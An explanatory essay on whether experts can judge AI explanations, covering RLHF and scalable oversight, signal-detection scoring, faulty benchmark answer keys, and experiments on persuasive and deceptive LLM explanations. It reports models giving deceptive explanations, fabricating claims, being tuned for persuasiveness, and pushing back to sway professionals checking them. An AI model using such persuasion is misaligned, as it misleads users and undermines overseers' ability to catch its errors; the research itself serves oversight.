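# Can experts tell accurate AI explanations from persuasive wrong ones?

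## What is judged, and how accuracy and persuasiveness are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually explain their answers. An explanation here means text that supports or accounts for the answer, including any step-by-step reasoning the reader can see. Doctors, lawyers and programmers decide whether to act on these explanations, and AI developers use people's judgments of them to train and check their models. Both uses assume that someone with the right training can tell an accurate explanation from a persuasive wrong one. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, researchers in medicine have mostly studied whether the model's diagnosis was right and have neglected how explanations affect the doctors who read them.

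A case from the expert-checked solutions in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task. A 37-year-old woman develops a clot in her leg, which spreads to her lungs, and her doctors start long-term treatment with a drug that slows clotting. Two months later her prothrombin time, one of two standard measures of how fast blood clots, is 23 seconds. The question is which clotting factor comes first in the pathway that her treatment targets. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 replies in several orderly paragraphs. It describes the two families of drugs she might be taking and how each works, then answers factor X. A doctor must accept or reject this answer, just as with a chatbot's wrong diagnosis of a rash.

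The correct answer is factor VII. The problem with GPT-4's reply is that it never mentions the raised prothrombin time, which means the drug is acting on the branch of the clotting system that factor VII starts. The clinician who reviewed the reply did not dispute its pharmacology. The reviewing clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, much longer than most doctors could spend on a chatbot's reply.

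### Answer, reasoning and account of the model

An AI's reply has three parts that can each be right or wrong independently: the final answer, the reasoning offered for it, and the account the reply gives, or seems to give, of how the model got there. The accuracy of an explanation depends only on the reasoning, which is accurate if its statements are true and its steps support the conclusion.

Right answers often come with bad reasoning. Recchia and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences in Lojban, a constructed language. Only one sentence in each pair was grammatical, and the models argued for each in turn. One argument for the grammatical sentence divided it wrongly into subject, predicate and object, and two experienced Lojban speakers both marked that step as flawed. In the coding part of the collection, GPT-4 wrote an argument with the correct verdict on each of 648 programs, and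 programmers found problems in 323 of the arguments. Some complaints were minor (one annotator only wanted a bug described more specifically), so the share of arguments with seriously bad reasoning is probably below half.

Checking an explanation sentence by sentence is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because wrong answers can rest on mostly acceptable sentences. For 55 questions on surgery, the researchers had models argue for both the right option and the wrong one. Two medical reviewers checked all 2,383 sentences and agreed on a flaw in only 598. Even if all 598 were in arguments for wrong answers, the reviewers would not have agreed on a flaw in around half the sentences on that side, assuming the arguments were of similar length.

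An explanation's account of how the model reached its answer is a different kind of claim, and medical knowledge does not help much in judging it. Those surgical arguments read as if someone had weighed the options, but the prompt had fixed each conclusion in advance. Similarly, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that a model with access to a library of documents may write an answer that does not reflect them, even when it attaches citations that look relevant. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the model's behaviour, and a reader could judge every medical statement in a text correctly without knowing whether the explanation is faithful.

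### Why training and oversight depend on these verdicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used way of shaping a model's behaviour. The model writes several responses to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its responses highly. The truth of a response affects training only through the raters' preferences. If raters prefer correct answers but also prefer answers that merely sound well argued, training favours both qualities, and nothing in the procedure separates them.

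Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep supervision working when models know more than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to study it with existing models, called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. For example, a group with no medical training might try to make a chatbot give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. Experts then judge how well the group did.

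The expert's verdict is the standard for judging accuracy, and Bowman and colleagues treat it as the upper bound on the quality of supervision a model could get. (Their own first experiment didn't need an expert's verdict because it used multiple-choice questions with an answer key.) How safe it is to rely on the expert depends on the field. On the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, two models from early 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were better than a clinician at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. Recchia and colleagues also criticize oversight research for mostly checking whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether they reject a bad argument for the right reason. When clinicians described the fault in a flawed medical answer, an AI grader judged that their description matched the reference in only 34% of cases.

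### Hits, false positives and the acceptance threshold

To score a judge, researchers need a reference label for each item, meaning a verdict they treat as correct. The label may come from an answer key, an expert panel or a machine check. They must also specify whether the item is an answer or an explanation, since the Lojban argument above would pass as one and fail as the other.

Two rates describe a judge who can only accept or reject items. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct items the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate, F, is the share of flawed items accepted. Neither rate is much use alone. For example, a judge who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate.

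Persuasiveness is how much an explanation raises the chance that a reader accepts the answer, right or wrong. It is also measured with H and F, by comparing readers who see the explanation with readers who see only the answer, and only a rise in H is desirable.

Signal detection theory separates a judge's skill from mere willingness to say yes. Psychologists first applied it to perception, in experiments such as listening for a tone. The version in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) carries over easily to judging explanations. Suppose each item gives the judge some impression of support. Correct items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every item whose impression is above some threshold. A judge who lowers the threshold accepts more correct items but also more flawed ones. To accept more correct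 items and fewer flawed ones, the judge must be better at telling the two groups apart. In the mid-twentieth century, radiologists discovered that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they had different thresholds.

The calculation uses a function called z, which turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. It gives the point below which that proportion of the curve lies, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. For 0.90 the point is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, and for 0.30 it is 0.52 below. Discrimination and threshold are then

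d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Discrimination, d', is the distance between the average correct item and the average flawed item, in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the judge cannot tell correct items from flawed ones. The value c is the distance of the judge's threshold from the neutral point halfway between the two averages. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting items, and a positive c means the judge leans towards rejecting them.

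Here is an invented example. A judge reviews a model's answers, first without explanations and then with polished ones.

| | Answers alone | With polished explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| False-positive rate, F | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| z(H) | 1.282 | 1.751 |
| z(F) | −0.524 | −0.050 |
| Discrimination, d' | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| Threshold, c | −0.38 | −0.85 |
| Wrong share of accepted items, if 80 of 100 are correct | 7.7% | 11.1% |
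| Wrong share of accepted items, if 20 of 100 are correct | 57% | 67% |

With explanations, the judge accepts more answers but is no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. The harm depends on how often the model is correct. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, the judge accepts 72 correct and 6 wrong answers without explanations, and an expected 76.8 correct and 9.6 wrong answers with them. If only 20 are correct, the judge accepts 18 correct and 24 wrong answers without explanations, and an expected 19.2 correct and 38.4 wrong answers with them, so two-thirds of the answers accepted with explanations are wrong.

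Only the threshold has moved here, but simpler scores would suggest a change in skill. With the good model, the share of correct verdicts rises slightly, from 86% to 87%, which looks like an improvement. The gap between H and F shrinks from 60 points to 48, which looks like a loss of skill. A lower threshold isn't always a mistake, because accepting more readily can raise overall accuracy when the model is usually right. Whether the extra errors are tolerable depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does.

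The measure d' is independent of the threshold only if both groups of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as especially doubtful, and it can be tested only if judges give graded ratings instead of accept-or-reject verdicts. A difference of a tenth or two in d' between studies probably means very little.

### The measures on real judges

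The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* reports a hit rate of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 0.56 for clinicians, which works out to a d' of about 1.26 and a c of about −0.77. The clinicians could tell correct solutions from flawed ones to some extent, but they accepted more than half of the flawed ones. Programmers judging GPT-4's arguments about code had rates of 0.93 and 0.08, for a d' of about 2.9 and almost no bias either way. This difference doesn't show that programmers are better judges than doctors, because Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose medical questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and the programmers had examined each program and written test cases before seeing any argument about it.

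Studies also differ in which decisions they count. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to ten datasets of people taking advice from AI systems, but counts only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. People look stubborn on this measure, switching to correct advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a positive c of roughly 0.6. A judge who readily approves whatever already seems right would not appear credulous in these data, which exclude cases of initial agreement. Four of the datasets included explanations, which made no clear overall difference to discrimination or threshold, though most were highlighted words or heatmaps rather than arguments written by a model.

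The real data closest to the invented example come from Chanda and colleagues, who also count only cases where the advice could change the outcome. Their 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology, answered questions alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama 4 Scout, along with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. When they judged that no source supported the answer, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 8% of the time. When they judged that at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time and wrong advice 65% of the time. Applying the formulas to these rates, the threshold c falls from about 0.9 to about −0.6, and d' falls from about 1.0 to 0.3. The fall in d' could easily be chance, since it rests on 48 cases of wrong advice, but the change in threshold is hard to attribute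 to chance.

It is less clear that the citations caused this, because the physicians judged for themselves which sources looked supportive, and support was not randomly assigned. Leaning towards acceptance was also reasonable on average, since the system was right on 93% of questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. Overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The harm occurred in a small group of cases where a wrong answer looked well sourced, in which physicians gave up a correct answer 15 times out of 23.

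### Why ratings of trust or clarity are no substitute

Many evaluations only ask readers how clear, trustworthy or satisfying an explanation was, without comparing their ratings to a reference label. If readers give 4.5 out of 5 to correct and flawed explanations alike, the average is excellent even though the ratings don't distinguish the two. A redesign that raises the average may only have lowered readers' threshold for rating any explanation highly. Satisfaction scores measure how reasonable an explanation feels. Orson Xu, who led a large trial of AI explanations in skin diagnosis, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that fluency "can make an answer feel more reasonable without making it more correct".

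Formal quality scales can also miss factual errors. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, a study of chatbot advice on bruised lungs, found that such scales measure qualities such as structure, completeness and presentation. Its separate search for errors found unsupported drug doses and guideline recommendations that do not exist.

Ratings can still be informative. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians were much more likely to give a negative rating when the model's response was biased, so some of them evidently noticed a problem. Even so, the physicians' own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

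## How experts label explanations, and how often they disagree

Every hit rate and false-positive rate depends on reference labels. Running a program can show that it fails, and software can check some mathematical proofs, but no machine can check most medical or legal arguments. For those, researchers ask experts to read the arguments, then combine the experts' verdicts into a label. The experts often disagree, and the rule for combining their verdicts affects how well a judge later scores.

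### Sentence-by-sentence review

The surgical and Lojban arguments in *FindTheFlaws* belong to a part called CELS, which also covers contract law and evidence law. Recchia and colleagues had two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, argue for both answers to each of its 113 two-option questions, which produced 452 arguments. Reviewers went through the arguments sentence by sentence and noted anything illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong.

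The reviewers were well qualified. A surgical resident eligible for a US medical licence and a British general practitioner read the surgical arguments. The main Lojban reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language. Three US attorneys with relevant experience read each legal argument. Many reviewers searched the internet, and some asked colleagues for a second opinion.

In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counted as flawed if both reviewers objected, correct if neither did, and disputed if only one did. In law, a sentence counted as flawed if two of the three reviewers objected and disputed if only one did.

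| Field | Sentences | Correct | Disputed | Flawed | Flawed, as a share of sentences with any objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2,383 | 1,306 | 479 | 598 | 56% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 528 | 308 | 1,102 | 78% |
| Law | 522 | 223 | 103 | 196 | 66% |

The surgical reviewers agreed on 80% of sentences, but most of these were sentences that neither reviewer objected to. Of the sentences that at least one reviewer objected to, both objected to only 56%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.58 for surgery, 0.66 for Lojban and between 0.51 and 0.53 for pairs of lawyers.

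Some of the disagreement was about which standard to apply, so more careful reading would not have settled it. One Lojban reviewer argued that in 18 questions both sentences were ungrammatical because they broke certain rules of construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such a rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

Recchia and colleagues left out sentences their reviewers disagreed on when they scored models and people. They also had three more clinicians review a sample of 204 surgical sentences. The two original reviewers had agreed on 168 of these, and the majority of the new clinicians matched their label 91% of the time. The majority objected to 11 of the 129 sentences that both original reviewers had passed, and passed 4 of the 39 that both had faulted. The 91% excludes the 36 disputed sentences, which were probably the hardest to judge. If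 the new clinicians had judged half of those correctly, their overall score would have been 84%.

A sentence that no expert objects to may still be wrong, because experts miss things. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers to judge a model's answers about their own papers. The experts readily noticed incorrect or incomplete answers. A structured list of 20 error types then appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The study was small and qualitative, but few readers could know a paper better than someone who wrote it.

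### Clinicians who sided with a model that was usually wrong

Disagreement was worse in Adversarial MedQA, a part of the collection with 319 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions with five options each. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that an early 2024 version of GPT-4 matched the answer key on only 64, or 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. For each question, two clinicians who hadn't seen the key read GPT-4's full reply, gave their own answers and assessed the reply.

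One of the two clinicians was always the same medical resident, who had passed a British postgraduate exam. Nine other clinicians, most of them British general practitioners, shared the second role. The resident agreed with GPT-4 on 63% of the questions and the nine others on 54%. Despite the median of 29 minutes per question, individual clinicians agreed with the key on between 51% and 59% of their questions. GPT-4 matched the key on only 64 questions, so these figures imply that the resident chose the same answer as GPT-4 when the key marked it wrong at least 137 times.

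Perhaps GPT-4's arguments persuaded the clinicians. Alternatively, the clinicians were right and the key was wrong, or the key reflected American practice where the clinicians had learned British practice. (Some questions may also have been too hard for them, with or without GPT-4's help.)

A change partway through the study partly tests whether GPT-4 was persuading the resident or the key was faulty. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 got only 20% of these questions right according to the key. The resident's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the key rose from 46% to 58%. A resident relying on sound medical knowledge would have had little reason to change answers because of a warning about GPT-4, so it seems that GPT-4 had been persuading the resident and did so less after the warning.

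I would not put much weight on it, though, if only because the other nine did not change. Their agreement with both GPT-4 and the key stayed at about 54%. The researchers also didn't assign the warning at random, so the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones. And the warning was partly a hint about the key. Someone who knows that GPT-4's answer conflicts with the key four times out of five can match the key more often by siding against GPT-4, without knowing any more medicine.

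The argument that the answer key is faulty rests on 97 questions for which neither clinician chose the key's answer. The published agreement rates imply that the two clinicians chose the same alternative in nearly 80 of them, and that in at least 60 this was GPT-4's answer. If they had been guessing, their answers would have been spread across the four other options. But both had read GPT-4's argument, so a shared answer could just as easily be a shared mistake as a sign of a faulty key. The study had no clinicians who answered without seeing GPT-4's reply, whose answers could have distinguished between these explanations.

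National practice does not seem to explain much of the gap. Among the nine, a surgical resident who had passed the US licensing exams and a doctor in the last stages of British licensing each agreed with the key 57% of the time, and the highest score in the group was only 59%. But those two doctors each answered just 35 questions, so either score could easily be off by 15 points.

Recchia and colleagues marked the 97 questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222, where at least one clinician agreed with the answer key. On those, a fresh clinician rejected 44% of the answers that the key counts as wrong, while o3-mini rejected 78%. This suggests that most of those answers really were wrong and that clinicians were persuaded or lacked the knowledge to object. The evidence isn't conclusive, because MedQA has been public since 2021 and its answers may have been in o3-mini's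 training data. The key is probably wrong for a fair number of the 97 excluded questions and a smaller share of the rest.

### Rejecting an argument without finding its fault

To test whether experts reject flawed items for the right reason, Recchia and colleagues scored whether experts rejected each flawed item and whether their description of the flaw matched the reference description. A Claude model judged whether the descriptions matched.

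| Material | Flawed items rejected | Fault description matched |
|---|---|---|
| Lojban sentences | 87% | 87% |
| Surgical sentences (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 85% |
| Legal sentences | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments with the wrong verdict on a program | 92% | 60% |
| Medical exam answers | 44% | 34% |

In law, the experts rejected about 160 of 196 flawed sentences but named the reference fault in only 115. Up to about a quarter of the rejections rested on a different objection. Some of those objections were valid, since a sentence can have two faults and the grading instructions required both descriptions to mention the same one explicitly. Still, a score based only on verdicts would have given all these rejections full credit.

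Arguments that reach the right verdict are even harder to check. The programmers who reviewed code could test it, and two of them working separately agreed 97% of the time on whether a program worked. They agreed far less about GPT-4's reasoning. Of the 323 arguments that had the correct verdict but drew an objection, most drew it from only one of the two programmers. When Recchia and colleagues used one programmer's comments as the reference, the other's matched only 26% of the time. Comments from the best model, o3-mini, matched 24% of the time.

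The researchers reviewed the failures and found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in arguments with correct conclusions. Readers may check an argument less carefully once they know its conclusion is correct. Some of the objections were minor, so the 26% reflects unclear standards as well as missed errors.

Planting the error is one way to get a more reliable label. For 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance, the researchers had GPT-4 insert a mistake into an expert's worked solution, then checked and corrected the result by hand, so they knew where each mistake was. Four of the corrupted solutions still reached the correct answer by coincidence. They did the same with 191 graduate-level science questions, and asked experts to make those mistakes subtle enough to fool a non-expert.

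Readers can disagree about where the first error is even when it was planted, because some may count a misleading but technically true step while others count only a false statement. When a model was given the correct and corrupted solutions side by side, its answer matched the recorded location of the first error in 93% of the 95 problems but only 74% of the science questions. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that models make on their own.

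### Checking the answer keys

Those graduate-level questions come from GPQA, a biology, physics and chemistry test that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Its most selective part, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. Recchia and colleagues hired 20 specialists, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, to check it, and set aside seven questions (under 4%) on which the specialists disagreed with the question's author. However, the specialists judged each question after reading a tidied version of the author's own solution, so they had seen an argument for the official answer, much as the clinicians had seen GPT-4's arguments.

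The true error rate could be higher. According to Recchia and colleagues, the GPQA researcher David Rein estimated in 2024 that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond answers were correct. They suspect 74% is too low, because OpenAI's o3 model matched the key on 87.7% of the questions, which would be difficult if more than 12.3% of the keys were wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has much more serious problems. It has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, and its makers described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

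In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every question by combining expert review with repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so the number of correct answer keys could be higher than 668. One question with a wrong key was about a fast method of generating text, in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the second model accepts a draft if the two models are identical. In theory it always does, but the key's answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations.

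The reference solutions were invalid more often than the reference answers. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 60% had a valid answer but 66% had an invalid solution, so at least a quarter combined a right answer with a faulty solution. The proportion was also at least a quarter in biology and medicine, and over a third in chemistry. Many of these faults were missing steps or garbled notation rather than false reasoning, but the solutions would still be a poor standard for judging explanations.

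After the corrections, models' scores rose roughly 8 to 12 points on the full set. On the questions with a corrected problem or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Part of this gain may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence about which answer keys to correct.

Other attempts to settle disputed answers have also produced disagreement. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 model answers graded as wrong on HLE's physics questions and three other tests, and decided whether the model, the grader or the test was at fault. Two students reviewed 196 of the cases and agreed on only 71% of them, even though both had an AI-written preliminary review. *Theoria* (2026) put nine disputes with the HLE key to a panel of four AI judges. The panel decided two against the key and one in its favour, and six remained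 ambiguous.

HLE also has a later, smaller revision, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and a language model compares each answer to the answer key. A model may score higher on HLE-Diamond than on the original because the answer keys are better, the mix of questions is different, or both.

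### Why better models expose more faulty keys

Errors in an answer key are concentrated among the questions that a good model appears to get wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50 of them, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If the model is right 90% of the time, it will be marked wrong for correct answers to 45 of those 50 questions, and it will answer 95 of the other 950 incorrectly. The key is then at fault in about a third of the model's apparent errors. If the model is right 98% of the time, the figures are 49 and 19, and the key is at fault in about 70% of the apparent errors.

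EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had an incorrect answer key, and the answer the models shared was correct in 61.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined each objection. Objections held up for 60 of the 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed with one another. They held up for 59 of the 94 questions on which all twelve models disagreed with the key and at least eight chose the same alternative. Clinicians have not yet confirmed these verdicts, and an AI auditor may share the other models' mistakes. But wrong keys are probably concentrated in Adversarial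 MedQA too, because Recchia and colleagues deliberately filled it with questions on which GPT-4 and the key disagreed.

### What label errors do to a measured error rate

Suppose that a share e of the items labelled flawed are in fact correct. A judge who accepts those items is right, but the score counts each acceptance as a false positive. If the judge accepts them as readily as other correct items, then

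measured F = (1 − e) × true F + e × H

where F is the false-positive rate and H the hit rate. The clinicians on the 222 reliable medical questions had a measured F of 0.56 and an H of 0.92. If 10% of the "flawed" labels were wrong, their true false-positive rate would be 0.52. If 30% were wrong, it would be 0.40, and their discrimination, d', would rise from about 1.26 to 1.65. To bring the clinicians down to the programmers' false-positive rate of 0.08, about 57% of the labels would have to be wrong. Faulty keys could therefore make these clinicians look noticeably worse than they are, but they are unlikely to explain most of the errors.

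The same amount of label error distorts a good judge's score much more. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct items and 5% of flawed ones. If 5% of the "flawed" labels are wrong, the judge's measured false-positive rate is 9.5%, nearly double the true rate, because half of the apparent false positives are correct items that were mislabeled.

Label errors can also inflate a judge's score. If the same argument misleads both the judge and the experts who write the labels, the experts label a flawed item "correct" and the judge gets credit for accepting it. Adding reviewers won't fix this if they all read the same persuasive text first. The programmers had some protection because they had tested each program before reading any argument about it.

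## What makes a wrong explanation convincing, and when an explanation helps the reader check

A wrong explanation may be convincing because it is fluent, long, confident, full of facts or seemingly logical. Researchers have studied some of these features by giving people different versions of a text and measuring how much each version changes their minds. Most of these readers were lay people, and experts might respond differently to some features.

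### Many factual claims

The largest of these experiments was about political opinions. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults online, without requiring expertise. Most talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

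The models used eight strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for just telling it to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

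A model with web search then rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Without that instruction, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

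Selecting replies for persuasiveness also reduced accuracy. At each turn, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a reward model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted would be most persuasive. With two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, models made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, which is almost seven inaccurate claims. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim.

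The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the drop in accuracy was small, but a second analysis supports the same conclusion. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that having many claims persuades people, and that models make more mistakes when they try to produce many.

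The study measured persuasion but not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, because political opinions have no correct answers. Experts would recognise more of the false claims in their own field. But each extra claim takes time to check, and the earlier results from dermatology physicians suggest that apparent evidence can sway trained readers too.

Questioning the model is an unreliable way to check it. In the same political experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes a study, *Persuasion Bombing*, in which professionals tried to check models' output and the models sometimes pushed back and tried harder to persuade them.

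### Logic that appears to hold

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations that argued for something false. In an online experiment, 589 people made 11,780 judgments about news headlines, a task that requires no professional training. When an AI system labelled a headline wrongly, adding a deceptive explanation strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than the wrong label alone did. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reported the same pattern with 1,192 participants.

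The deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. Honest explanations often support what the reader already believes, which leaves less room for a change of mind, so this difference does not necessarily mean that false arguments are more persuasive.

The participants found deceptive explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, and those explanations changed their beliefs less. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot invalid arguments would make them harder to mislead.

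That would help only when a wrong explanation is invalid, and many are valid arguments from false premises. Suppose a headline reports that a new drug works. "The newspaper has made mistakes before, so the drug does not work" is invalid, and a careful reader with no medical knowledge can see that. "The drug failed its only trial, so there is no good evidence that it works" is a reasonable argument, but it is useless if the drug passed. The reader needs to know the trial's result to reject it.

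Language models' wrong answers often have this second form. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words. The table shows the results when the prompt asked for an explanation.

| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62% | 49% |
| Correct reasoning | 58% | 46% |
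| Response includes an explanation | 93% | 92% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning shown | 86% | 85% |

The passage made the models answer incorrectly more often, but their responses were still almost as likely to include an explanation that led to the stated answer. The models also tended to rate problems as easier when the passage was included.

These figures compare two versions of the problems, so they don't directly show that wrong answers came with explanations as complete as those for right answers. But even if every correct answer followed from the reasoning shown, at least about 70% of the wrong answers to problems with the passage did too. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed would have accepted those wrong answers. The study had no human participants; one language model graded the responses, and a second agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

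Solving a microeconomics problem usually starts with deciding what kind of situation it describes, such as whether a consumer will buy some of both goods or spend everything on one. A model can get this wrong and still do all the algebra that follows correctly. An economist could catch the error by checking the setup, which takes knowledge of economics as well as logic.

Experts should therefore have an advantage over lay readers here, but only if they compare the argument with the facts of the case. For example, GPT-4's earlier reply about clotting factors looked sound until one compared it with the patient's test result.

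### Fluency, length and tone

Fluency is hard to study separately because almost everything a current model writes is fluent. One approach is to ask the model for different styles. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 320 lay participants predictions from GPT-4o about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, and each participant made 20 decisions.

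Neutral explanations produced the clearest rise in how often people followed GPT-4o, so an ordinary, well-written explanation seems to have been enough to increase reliance. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase it further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and make decisions less accurate, but accuracy did not change detectably in any group.

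In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in reliance came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, so it did little to help participants. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than GPT-4o, as were 31% of those who saw a neutral explanation. Only 23% and 24% of those who saw the two persuasive styles were more accurate, although that difference could be due to chance.

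Text may raise confidence whatever it contains. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges in place of human readers. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they did raise the judges' confidence, and a control text with no useful content had a similar effect. When the input data were abnormal, the explanations also seemed to make the judges less likely to flag a forecast as unreliable. Because the judges were language models, these results are better evidence about automated graders than about people.

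The evidence on length is indirect. Pauli and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that asking a model for a different persuasive style changes the length of its text considerably, and that limiting the length can make the text less persuasive. Longer texts may persuade more because they contain more claims, because they look more thorough, or because readers get tired of checking them. These results do not show which of these reasons apply.

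None of these experiments varied confident tone or vagueness by itself. The extremely persuasive style is the closest test of tone, but it mixed confidence with exaggeration. The political experiments suggest that specific claims persuade people better than vague ones. Vagueness may still make a wrong explanation harder for an expert to catch, because the expert can look up a stated drug dose but not a statement that treatment "should be adjusted as appropriate".

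### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations can improve decisions, but only to the extent that they help the reader verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, and has to solve the maze only if the path fails.

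Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. A network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once.

If the path or the colouring passes the check, it doesn't matter whether the system reasoned carefully or guessed. An explanation can therefore help the reader check an answer without being faithful to how the system found it. Nor is faithfulness enough to make an answer checkable. For example, a system that classifies a product review as fake might highlight the words that most influenced it, but even if the highlighting is perfectly faithful, the reader can't tell from it whether the review is fake.

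Some explanations allow only a partial check. For example, if the path drawn through a maze hits a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through. A reader who treats a bad explanation as proof of a wrong answer will sometimes reject a correct answer.

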